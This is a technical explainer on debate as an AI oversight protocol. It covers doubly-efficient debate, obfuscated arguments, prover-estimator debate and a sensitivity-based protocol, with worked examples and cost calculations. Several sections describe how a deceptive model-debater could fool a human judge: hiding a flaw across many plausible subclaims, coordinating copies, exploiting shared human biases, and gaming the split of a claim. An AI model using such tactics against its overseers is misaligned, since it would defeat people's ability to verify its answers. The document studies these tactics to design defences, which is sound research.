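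Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition by comparing an average with a parity. Suppose $M$ picks one of 1,000 studies at random and reports whether a reader finds it flawed. Shifting every study's probability of being found flawed by 0.001 shifts the probability that $M$ reports a flaw by at most 0.001, so $K$ is 1. Now suppose $M$ reports whether the number of studies found flawed is odd or even. If no reader would find a flaw in any of them, $M$ always reports "even". If each study instead has a 0.001 probability of being found flawed, $M$ reports "odd" about 43% of the time, so $K$ is more than 400. The answer to the parity question, which the halving game settled with a single query, is therefore close to meaningless if the reader makes occasional mistakes.

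Votes lie in between. Suppose $M$ asks 10,001 people the same question and reports the majority view. If 60% of the population would say yes, a small shift in opinion would not change the result, and $K$ is about 9. If only 50.3% would say yes, a small shift can reverse the result, and $K$ is about 76. Checking a conclusion by debate takes much less work when the conclusion would survive a modest change in everybody's opinions than when it is a close call.

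When $K$ is large, the judge has to detect discrepancies of the order of $1/K$. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the judge needs a number of answers proportional to $K^2$. Following the instructions without any debate takes at most $T$ answers, so the debate saves human effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. In the close vote, $K^2$ is about 5,800, which is of the same order as the 10,001 answers that the vote takes. Every computation of $T$ steps satisfies the protocol's condition with some $K$ proportional to $T$, but the judge then needs a number of answers proportional to $T^2$, far more than running the computation directly would take.

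The judge also has to know $K$ beforehand, because it determines how many people to ask and how large a discrepancy to tolerate. The paper doesn't estimate $K$ for the caffeine review. Judging the robustness of a plan written in ordinary language could be difficult.

### When Alice also has to find the plan

So far the instructions have come from the researcher. More often a person will want to ask the model a question without instructions and let it work out how to answer. In that case Alice first writes a *witness* $w$, which is a proposed solution with a justification. In the caffeine example, $w$ is a research plan with a reason for each step. The instructions $M$ are then to check that every step of the plan is clearly justified, and to carry the plan out. The debate proceeds as before, with $w$ as part of the input.

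These are the costs for all the settings, where $l$ is the length of one oracle query and $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a fixed multiple of":

| Setting | Theorem | Honest debaters' time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent judgement, memory $S$ | 5.1 | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(1)$ | always |
| Consistent judgement, cross-examination | 5.3 | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ | always |
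| Varying judgement, cross-examination | 6.2 | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+l\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ | at least 3/5 |
| Alice proposes the solution, consistent judgement | 7.1 | $O(T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ | always |
| Alice proposes the solution, varying judgement | 7.2 | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+l\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ | at least 3/5 |

The last two rows count the honest debaters' time only after Alice has the witness. Finding a good plan may take her far longer than polynomial time, and no theorem guarantees that she will find one. If she fails, the judge gets no useful answer, but an honest Bob can still stop her from passing off a bad plan as a good one.

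### What a constant number of judgements means

For $K=1$, the judge's workload is constant when judgements vary, so a review with a trillion steps requires no more human answers than one with a thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the goal as training on an entire legal contract by showing a human rater only a small, fixed number of its sentences. That number may be small, but the method requires many raters.

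The printed protocol sets $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$ and has the judge collect $r = 192\,d^2\log 100$ answers, where the logarithm is the natural one. With $K=1$ this gives

$$r = 192\times 150^2\times 4.605 \approx 19.9\ \text{million}.$$

All these people answer the same question, such as whether one particular caffeine study has a clear flaw. The judge rules against Alice if the share who say yes differs from her figure by at least $1/(4d)$, or 1/600. The sample must therefore be large enough to tell 75% from about 75.2%. If each answer takes a minute, a single dispute takes about 166 years of full-time work. For the vote with a 60% majority, where $K$ is 9, the formula gives 1.6 billion answers. Even with $K=1$, asking people about every step directly would take fewer answers unless the review had more than about 20 million steps.

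These numbers come from the proof in the paper's 2023 version. The factor 150 ensures that all the small errors together shift the final probability by at most 1/150. The judge's estimate must be accurate to within $1/(8d)$. With $N$ answers, the proof bounds the chance of a sampling error larger than $e$ by $2\exp(-e^2N/3)$. Setting $e=1/(8d)$ and $N=192d^2\log 100$ makes this bound exactly 2/100.

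These constants are far from optimal. A standard alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, bounds the same chance by $2\exp(-2e^2N)$, so the judge can ask a sixth as many people without any other change. The proof still reaches 3/5 and 2/5 if $d$ is $50K$ instead of $150K$, which reduces the number by another factor of nine. Together, these changes cut the 19.9 million to about 370,000. The proof also has to cover instructions that give the right result barely two times in three. If they are right 99% of the time and $K$ is 1, the same argument works with $d=3$, and about 1,300 answers settle a dispute. The number of answers needed therefore depends heavily on how clear-cut the question is, which the theorem's $O(K^2)$ does not show.

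The honest side's guaranteed win rate of 3/5 also has more to do with the question than with the liar. For a true claim, the proof arrives at

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{150}\right)\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^2\approx 0.63.$$

The 2/3 is the reliability of $M$. One factor of 49/50 allows for an unlucky sample by the judge, and the other for mistakes in Alice's estimates. With instructions that are right 99% of the time, the same formula gives 94%. Irving (2023) remarked in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, on a forum for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that all that matters about the success probabilities is that they exceed 1/2. If each debate has a 3/5 chance of being right, the majority verdict of about a hundred debates is 98% reliable, though each debate may involve a dispute with its own round of questions.

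### What the computer-checked proof covers

The same researchers formalised the stochastic theorem in Lean, mainly, they say, to learn the language. The constants in the Lean version differ from the printed ones, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version. The 20 million figure therefore applies to the printed protocol and shouldn't be used as an estimate for a real one.

The Lean and printed versions differ in other ways too, according to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry. The Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not other computing time or memory. It also assumes the Lipschitz condition only for the question under debate, while the printed definition requires it for every possible input, so the formalised theorem is slightly stronger.

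Irving explains that the coin toss in the Lean code is a fixed part of the protocol and doesn't use numbers from copies of the debaters. This is the change that matters most in practice. Anyone with a trustworthy source of random numbers can do the same, which stops a pair of secretly coordinating copies from rigging the toss.

A computer-checked proof rules out errors in the reasoning from the definitions to the theorem. Lean can't check whether people and language models fit those definitions, which is an empirical question. Irving himself called the paper "just a baby step".

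### What the honest debaters must be capable of

The honest debaters have to predict what people would say, and the printed proof requires them to do so very accurately. With $K=1$, an honest Alice must state each probability to within $1/(8d)$, which is 1/1,200. She does this by drawing $192\,d^2\log(100T)$ answers from the oracle at every step. For a review of a million steps, that is about 80 million simulated answers per step, or 80 trillion in all. This counts as efficient under the theorem because the total grows only slightly faster than $T$. A model that can state the probability outright would avoid the sampling but would still need the same accuracy.

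Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overstate what models can do, and leave open whether an approximately correct picture of human judgement would be enough for the debaters. An honest Bob who misjudges public opinion could abort a sound argument and lose. He could also let an error pass because he and Alice share a mistaken belief.

Accurately predicting human judgments does not help when people themselves are wrong, because the protocol checks whether Alice has followed the instructions as people would judge them. If most people overlook a certain kind of flaw in a study, an honest debater who points it out loses the dispute, and a liar can build an argument on that flaw. The model allows for random disagreement among people, but it treats the answer produced by a shared bias as correct. The researchers' slides about the paper list this problem as future work, since debaters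 may seek out questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

Cross-examination requires the copies of a model to be independent. Two copies can follow the same hidden plan even if earlier messages are removed from their contexts. Trusted random numbers solve this problem only for the coin toss.

The human judge in the theorem is also absent once the model is in use. During training, people answer the judge's queries, and their answers determine which debater wins. After training, Alice and Bob still debate, but no one answers queries, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. An honest and competent Bob still blocks false claims, but a malicious Bob can now block true ones as well, because no one is consulted who could expose his baseless objections. If Bob has learned to stay silent, the protocol does not prevent Alice from lying.

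Finally, $M$ must consist of steps that people could check, and the complete transcript must be short enough for an honest debater to produce. The judge need not read the transcript, but careful people with a great deal of time could have read it all and agreed with each step. A model may reach a correct conclusion quickly without being able to produce such a transcript, for instance through a learned intuition that it can't break down into checkable steps. Irving expected later work to need further oracles to represent heuristics that machines have and people lack. Giving both debaters unlimited computing power again would bring back a problem that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, in which a liar quickly produces an argument that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute.

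## What if the liar hides a flaw that nobody can find?

Alice could give only an outline if the full transcript that doubly-efficient debate requires is too long to write down. She splits her claim into a few large subclaims, Bob picks one that he disputes, she splits that one, and they continue until a person can judge what is left. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, calculate how much less the debaters have to write when there are two levels. If the model's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each step would take another 1,000 to spell out for a person, the full transcript has a million entries, but the debaters write only about 2,000.

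This works only if Bob picks the right subclaim, and a liar can split a claim so that Bob can't tell which one that is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters may know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it.

### A lie about a prime number

Suppose Alice claims that a large number $N$ is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly find out that the claim is false, because a number can be shown to be composite without finding its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if $N$ is an odd prime, then $2^{N-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $N$. For $N = 91$ the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable test of the same kind, works quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long.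 Nobody has published a fast way to factor a number like Alice's, and RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard.

If $N$ were composite, it would have a factor no larger than $\sqrt{N}$. Alice therefore defends her claim that $N$ is prime by dividing the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{N}$ into $q$ intervals and claiming, for each interval, that it contains no factor of $N$. If all $q$ subclaims were true, $N$ would be prime, but exactly one is false. To name it, Bob would have to know roughly where the factor lies, and if he could do this round after round, he would end up factoring $N$. Alice doesn't know which subclaim is false either, but she only has to write down the boundaries of the intervals.

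Bob can only guess which interval contains the factor. With ten intervals per round, he picks the right one with probability 1/10. After any wrong pick, the debate ends at a short interval with no factor in it, which the judge checks before ruling for Alice. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Narrowing its smaller factor down to a single number would take about 308 rounds, so Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in $10^{308}$. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that the honest opponent can do no better than guess at random.

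In the halving game, Bob could check Alice's midpoint statements by working out the true tally, given enough computing power. Here he would need to solve a harder problem than the one under debate.

### Debates about icebergs

Researchers had known for several years that optimal play in a debate might be intractable. Barnes and Christiano found that people could exploit this in ordinary language. They had people debate physics problems involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string before human judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would be about things the judge didn't already know.

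The team found remedies for several simpler tricks. Cross-examination, for example, stops a debater from redefining an ambiguous statement once it comes under attack. But they found no remedy for obfuscation, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

The method is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, a liar can take a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert both $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". The first assertion is wrong if $A$ is false and the second is wrong if $A$ is true, so exactly one is wrong, but a debater who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which. Each assertion can be split again with a new statement. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, one of them false, and anyone who checks one at random will find it correct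 99.9% of the time. In a physics debate, the liar looks for a subclaim that would probably hold if the false answer were right and has about even odds otherwise. By repeating this many times, the liar collects several false assumptions that help defend the answer.

Honest arguments look much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest argument trees that had reached around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed at most over whether something was almost certain or 96% likely, and a judge would often have needed 99% confidence to favour the honest side. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater defends a long chain of plausible steps and the other insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. An experienced physicist might sense that the liar's approach is odd, but have no argument for this that a layperson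 could follow.

In the RSA example, by contrast, the honest debater could point out that checking a proof about primality tests is much easier than searching for factors, and Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular case would defeat a real debate. Their evidence from physics consists of worked examples without success rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. So the experiment shows that skilled people can construct such arguments, but not how often trained models would. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless treats obfuscation as the main way a trained debate could fail to reproduce the result of the full computation.

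Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if picking steps at random would expose it when it is wrong. The argument must be either small or robust enough that it would take many errors to make its conclusion false.

### Testing Alice on a problem with a known answer

One possible remedy is to let Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims to know. In the factoring example, Bob secretly chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice which interval contains a factor of the product. Because Bob knows the factors, he catches the copy in a lie if it claims that no interval contains one.

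Brown-Cohen and Irving explored this in 2024 and found that it works only if Bob can produce problems together with their solutions and Alice can't distinguish these from the problems that come up in the debate. Multiplying primes meets both conditions, but some other problems don't. In the proof-of-work puzzles used by cryptocurrencies, for example, the task is to find an input for which a scrambling function gives a prescribed kind of result, and making up a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one. Alice can also avoid the test by replying that she doesn't know. That would count against her only if Bob could show that his problem was no harder than the disputed one, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* has no general method for showing this.

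### Bob gives probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the protocol so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, now called the *estimator*, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice must then say which of Bob's probabilities are wrong, and whether they are too high or too low. The paper compares this to code review, where a reviewer who can't find the bug in a long, messy function can still judge that it probably has one and ask for better tests.

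Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule $M$, such as a majority vote, that computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. They also agree on the number $d$ of times that Alice will split a claim and on a number $\rho$, explained below, that limits how fragile her arguments may be. The protocol below uses the reward sizes from the proofs in the July 2026 version.

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no, and if this matches Alice's answer, she earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$.
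2. Alice declares Bob's probability $p$ for the current claim too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of answers to the subclaims is. This also fixes his probability for each single subclaim.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and $M$ turns it into an answer for the current claim, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", she earns a multiple of $M - p$. If she said "too high", she earns the same multiple of $p - M$. The multiple is $1/\rho^d$ in the first round and grows by a factor of $\rho$ each round.
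5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob is committed to the probability he gave it.
6. After $d$ rounds, the judge answers the claim that is left. Alice earns the full difference between the judge's answer and Bob's probability if she predicted its direction, and loses that amount if she predicted the opposite one.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. Step 4 checks whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous one. At the end, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate gives the judge the evidence, so Alice can't invent a different story for each branch.

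To see what happens when Alice is honest, take the question of whether caffeine improves exam results, and let $M$ be a majority vote among three trials. Trials 1 and 2 found an improvement and trial 3 did not, so the right answer is yes. Let $\rho = 2$ and $d = 1$, which means that Alice splits the claim once and the judge then reads one trial. Alice answers yes. These are her average earnings against three versions of Bob:

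| Bob's behaviour | Opening | Consistency check | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 100%, and the truth about each trial | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| States 20%, then the truth about each trial | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| States 20%, then 60% for trials 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The Bob in the second row contradicts himself, because his answers about the trials imply that caffeine works for certain. Alice, who said that 20% was too low, earns half of the 0.8 difference. The Bob in the third row stays consistent by claiming that exactly one of the first two trials probably failed, with a 40% chance for each. Alice then sends trial 1 to the judge, who sees that it succeeded, and she earns the difference between 100% and 60%. With either lie, Bob earns 0.20 less than he would by telling the truth.

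The rewards must grow from stage to stage for this to work. If every stage counted equally, the third Bob would take 0.8 from Alice in the opening by stating 20% and lose only 0.4 to the judge. An early lie is exposed only later, so the later rewards must be large enough to outweigh what Bob gained from it.

### Why it doesn't pay to obfuscate

Suppose Alice falsely claims that $N$ is prime and splits the claim into ten subclaims, each that a particular interval contains no factor. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and puts the probability that $N$ is prime at practically zero, so Alice gains nothing in the opening. Bob then states that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one, which gives every subclaim a 90% probability of being true. None of Bob's combinations has all ten subclaims true, which agrees with his opening estimate, so Alice gains nothing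 from the consistency check either.

Alice must now pick an interval and say in which direction 90% is wrong. Suppose the judge can settle the matter at this point. If she says "too low", she is right nine times in ten and earns 0.1, and once in ten she loses 0.9:

$$\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot 0.1 - \tfrac{1}{10}\cdot 0.9 = 0.$$

"Too high" also gives zero. If Alice splits the interval further and Bob keeps spreading his doubt evenly, her average gain remains zero. She would have done better to answer truthfully that $N$ is composite, if she had a robust argument for it. These rules shift the disadvantage of not knowing where the flaw is from Bob to Alice.

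If Alice knew the factor, perhaps because she had chosen $N$ herself, she could pick the bad interval, say "too high" and earn 0.9. The theorem deals with this by letting Bob run Alice's program as part of his own, so he can find whatever she can. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) assumes a similar balance for language models. In the discussion below that post, Irving explained that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. He added that if Alice is a very different or stronger model, we should expect her to find arguments Bob can't defend against.

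### How fragile an argument may be

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true because ten subclaims are all true, and Bob replies that exactly one of them is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He is wrong by only 0.1 about each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion. With $\rho = 2$ and one split, Alice earns nothing until the end, when the judge confirms a subclaim that Bob said was 90% likely to be true. Bob benefits from lying because she gets 0.1 instead of the 0.25 she would have earned if he had been honest.

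To exclude this, honest Alice may only use arguments in which small errors about the subclaims cause at most moderately larger errors about the conclusion. Let $z^*$ be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and $z$ a list drawn from Bob's probabilities. The argument is *$\rho$-stable* if, for every $\epsilon$ and every way in which Bob might assign probabilities,

$$\Pr[z_i \ne z_i^*] \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z) \ne M(z^*)] \le \rho\,\epsilon .$$

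Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most of 60 trials found an effect, and 40 of them did. To destroy the majority, Bob has to get at least 10 of these 40 wrong at the same time. If he gets each wrong with probability at most 1%, he gets 0.4 wrong on average, so he can reach 10 at most 4% of the time. The same calculation works for any small error rate, so $\rho$ is 4 for a two-thirds majority. For other arguments with 60 subclaims the number can be very different:

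| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 trials must have found an effect, and did | 1 of 60 | 60 |
| Majority vote, 31 trials found an effect | 1 of 31 | 31 |
| Majority vote, 40 trials found an effect | 10 of 40 | 4 |
| Majority vote, all 60 trials found an effect | 30 of 60 | 2 |

The smallest possible $\rho$ is a quantity that complexity theorists already knew as *fractional block sensitivity*.

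The first definition of stability, in the June 2025 preprint, used *conditional* probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. It covered only a Bob whose error about each subclaim stays small whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims were. Such a Bob's errors hardly ever coincide. With a 1% error rate for each of the 60 trials, he gets 10 of the 40 wrong at once less than one time in 100 billion, so the argument looks almost perfectly stable.

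But Bob can make his errors coincide by dividing the 40 trials into four groups of ten and giving each group a 1% chance of being wrong as a whole. Each trial still has a 1% error rate, but the majority now fails 4% of the time. The July 2026 version repairs the theorem by defining stability with *marginal* probabilities, Bob's overall probability for each subclaim, as in the formula above. Alice now looks for the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth. The June 2025 post's account of stability is therefore out of date, although the basic idea of the protocol has not changed.

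The problem is worst for arguments in which every step has to be right, as in most mathematical proofs. If ten subclaims must all be true, $\rho$ is 10. Running the protocol with $\rho = 10$ is possible, but each additional round would divide an honest Alice's guaranteed reward by ten, and she would do no better than if Bob picked subclaims at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims in Lean and using the debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

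Barnes praised the theorem in the discussion of the 2025 post, but did not think it should change many minds about how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. The challenge in 2020 had been to distinguish honest arguments that are long and fragile from dishonest ones that look the same. By Barnes's account, the new protocol doesn't solve the original examples, since it keeps the dishonest arguments from winning by accepting neither kind. That seems right, because an honest debater who knows the answer but has only a fragile argument for it is no better off than before. The theorem adds a guarantee that a liar can't gain by obfuscating, and a precise condition under which honest arguments still succeed.

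We don't yet know how often honest arguments meet this condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that von Neumann's majority-vote technique can make an argument stable if every basic claim in it has enough independent evidence. The protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. If 60 trials all used the same faulty exam, they could all be wrong for the same reason, and a two-thirds majority among them would be no better evidence than one trial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore warn that independence, unlike stability, matters for safety whenever debaters use this technique.

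### What the theorem guarantees

Let $V$ be Alice's total payoff, $L(x)$ the right answer to question $x$, and $\mu$ the distribution of questions. In the July 2026 version, the two halves of the theorem are as follows.

- *Completeness*: suppose that Alice can answer every subclaim of her argument correctly, and that the argument is $\rho$-stable, each on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions. Then she has a strategy that earns her, on all but a fraction $2\gamma$ of questions, at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average over the random draws, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
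- *Soundness*: for every strategy $A$ of Alice's and every $\eta > 0$, there is a Bob for whom

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[V] \;<\; \frac{\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta .$$

This Bob is a circuit of size $O(q\cdot 2^{3q}\cdot n\,d^2/\eta^2)$, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. Each gate may run Alice's program once. The soundness half doesn't require that Alice's argument be stable or that anyone be able to answer her subclaims, so it covers obfuscated arguments.

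An honest Alice can secure $1/\rho^{d+1}$, so an Alice who is wrong more often than $\eta$ allows would do better by becoming honest. Training that reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader should therefore end with an Alice who is almost always right. If each condition for completeness fails on at most 1% of questions, and $\eta$ and the remaining error of training are both at most 1% of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, the proof shows that her error rate is below 5%.

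Suppose Alice splits each claim into three subclaims and takes a majority vote, over five levels. A majority of three has $\rho = 2$ if one of the three disagrees. With $q = 3$, $\rho = 2$ and $d = 5$, an honest Alice earns at least $1/2^6 = 1/64$, and one who is always wrong earns less than $\eta$. To guarantee that honesty pays better, $\eta$ must be below 1/64. At that value, leaving out the unknown constant in the $O$, Bob's size is

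$$3\cdot 2^{9}\cdot 5^2\cdot 64^2\cdot n \;\approx\; 1.6\times 10^{8}\, n .$$

For a question of 1,000 bits, this is 160 billion gates, each of which may run Alice once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this is true only in the sense that it is a fixed multiple of hers when $q$, $\rho$, $d$ and $n$ are fixed. The argument has only $3^5 = 243$ claims at the bottom, so at this size checking them all would take far less computation.

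Larger arguments don't help in this example. Because of the $1/\eta^2$ term, Bob's size grows by a factor of at least $\rho^2 = 4$ with each level, while the number of claims only triples. Under this bound, the protocol saves work in the long run only if $\rho^2$ is less than $q$, for instance when each claim rests on a majority of five unanimous subclaims. Then $\rho$ is 5/3, and Bob's size grows by a factor of about 2.8 per level while the argument grows by a factor of five.

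Using a great deal of evidence for each claim to achieve stability greatly raises the upper limit on what Bob needs, because that limit includes the factor $2^{3q}$. The factor arises because the proof has Bob assign a probability to every one of the $2^q$ combinations of answers. With the 60 trials from the earlier example, it is $2^{180}$, or about $10^{54}$. A cleverer Bob might manage with much less. UK AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether any of the factors in the limit can be removed.

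### A Bob that nobody can build

With Alice's strategy already fixed, the proof constructs Bob by improving him step by step. At first, he gives every combination of answers the same probability. The procedure then looks for a test, built from Alice's strategy, whose average result on the true answers differs by at least a small amount $\delta$ from its average result on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. If there is such a test, the procedure shifts Bob's probabilities slightly to reduce the difference, then looks for another.

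Alice's rewards are tests of this kind. If Bob stated the exact truth, she could earn nothing after the opening, because the truth is consistent with itself and with the judge's answers. So once no test can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth by $\delta$ or more, Alice can earn at most $2\delta$ per round. Bob may still be wrong about particular subclaims, but Alice can't exploit those errors on average.

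Standard results about this kind of improvement, known as *online gradient descent*, show that each round of the debate needs at most $9\cdot 2^q/\delta^2$ corrections. In the example with $q=3$ and $d=5$, $\delta$ is 1/704, so the limit is about 36 million. The finished Bob is the list of corrections, which he applies in order to each new question, so his size is limited too.

However, nobody can carry out this procedure. Checking whether a test distinguishes Bob from the truth requires knowing the true answers to Alice's subclaims, including the ones that nobody can work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can't be run, because finding the true answers takes exponential computing power. They prove that a small Bob exists, but their proof gives no practical way to find him.

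In practice, training would have to find a good enough Bob using only the judge's answers and the consistency checks, and no theorem guarantees that it will. Bob also has to keep up with Alice, because a Bob who beats one of her strategies may fail against the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a first attempt with small language models, in which Bob's estimates did not reliably improve.

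A weak Bob would also make the results of training hard to interpret. Alice's average payoff indicates whether training has succeeded only if Bob plays as well as the theorem assumes. In that case, a payoff near $1/\rho^{d+1}$ means that she is usually right. If Bob makes exploitable mistakes, Alice can reach the same payoff by lying.

### Honest on average

Even with the right Bob, soundness holds only on average over the distribution $\mu$. The theorem limits Alice's average payoff over many questions, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular false answer will be exposed. The judge in this protocol doesn't declare a winner, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payoff on any one question as an imperfect signal of whether Alice was right.

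This limit requires a larger Bob when lies are rarer. If Alice lies on 1% of questions, an honest strategy would earn her only $0.01/64$ more in the example above, so $\eta$ has to be a hundred times smaller. Bob's size then rises by a factor of 10,000, to about $1.6\times10^{12}\,n$. For one lie in a million questions, it is about $1.6\times10^{20}\,n$. The verifier in the graph protocol doesn't have to do any extra work when lies are rare.

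The theorem also doesn't cover questions from a distribution other than the one Bob was built for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that an average-case analysis was necessary, but left proving this as an open question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since given a protocol with a worst-case guarantee for the same class of stable problems.

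## Can honesty be the best strategy on every single question?

Prover–estimator debate guarantees that lying brings no advantage, but only on average and only against a Bob whom nobody knows how to build. Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol covers the same class of questions and removes both limitations. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but she now has to say which are true. Instead of estimating probabilities, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her answers at random and disputes it.

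Their example is an AI agent that has carried out a research project in social science. Alice claims that a certain statistical assumption in the project is justified. Both sides agree that it is if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice reports that two thirds of the papers do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most half of the papers really support the assumption, so at least one sixth of all the papers are ones that she has falsely counted as support. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, and he hits a lie with probability at least

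$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac14.$$

Bob only needs to know how many papers Alice must have lied about, not which ones. Alice therefore gains nothing from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule $M$ that computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its $q$ subclaims, on the number of levels $d$, and on a limit $\rho$ for how sensitive an argument may be.

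1. Alice answers the question with yes or no.
2. She splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims and answers each one. If $M$ turns these answers into something other than her answer to the current claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the outcome of $M$ is to errors in Alice's answers. If the result is above $\rho$, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. It becomes the current claim, and Alice has to stand by her answer to it.
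5. After $d$ levels, a person judges the claim that is left. Alice wins if the verdict matches her answer.

Here, as Li and colleagues point out, Bob only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument, so a short trusted program could in principle play his part. In the halving game, he had to know which of her statements were false.

The rule $M$ must also reject any split that doesn't settle the claim. Otherwise Alice could list 99 papers that favour her, leave out the rest, and still answer every question truthfully. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check whether a split is proper. A deceptive Alice would have good reason to target this assumption, because Bob can't sample a paper that isn't on the list.

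### Where Bob should look

The calculation in step 3 gives the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument. Let $f$ be the rule $M$ applied to the current claim, and let $z$ be Alice's list of answers. A set $B$ of answers is a *sensitive block* if reversing all of them at once changes the outcome $f(z)$. Now give every sensitive block a weight $w_B \ge 0$, so that the blocks containing any one answer weigh at most 1 together, and make the total weight as large as possible:

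$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)=\max\sum_B w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{B\ni i} w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every answer } i.$$

Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, obtain this quantity by relaxing an older one, in which every weight has to be 0 or 1 and the maximum is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Fractional weights let the blocks overlap.

The weights also give the best way to hide a lie. Suppose the truth differs from Alice's list in exactly one block, chosen at random, with block $B$ having probability $w_B/\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)$. Then her conclusion is always false, but each answer is false with probability at most $1/\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)$.

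Bob's search is the *dual* of this linear program. He gives each answer a weight $t_i \ge 0$, so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1, and makes the total as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)=\min\sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

By a standard theorem on linear programs, the maximum and the minimum are equal. Bob then picks answer $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block $B$, because correcting them would change the outcome. Hence

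$$\Pr[\text{Bob picks a wrong answer}] = \frac{\sum_{i\in B}t_i}{\sum_j t_j} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)} \;\ge\; \frac1\rho .$$

The best weights can be unequal. Suppose a claim holds if a dataset is genuine and at least two of three analyses of it are sound, and Alice says yes to all four. The smallest sensitive blocks are the dataset alone and each pair of analyses. The dataset gets weight 1 and each analysis gets 1/2. The weights total 5/2, so Bob checks the dataset with probability 2/5 and each analysis with probability 1/5. He then catches Alice 40% of the time, whether the dataset is fake or two analyses are unsound. If he picked uniformly among the four, he would expose a fake dataset only 25% of the time.

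For votes and chains of reasoning, the weights follow from symmetry. For an arbitrary rule, the program can have almost $2^q$ constraints, so Bob can solve it directly only if $q$ is small or the rule has a simple structure.

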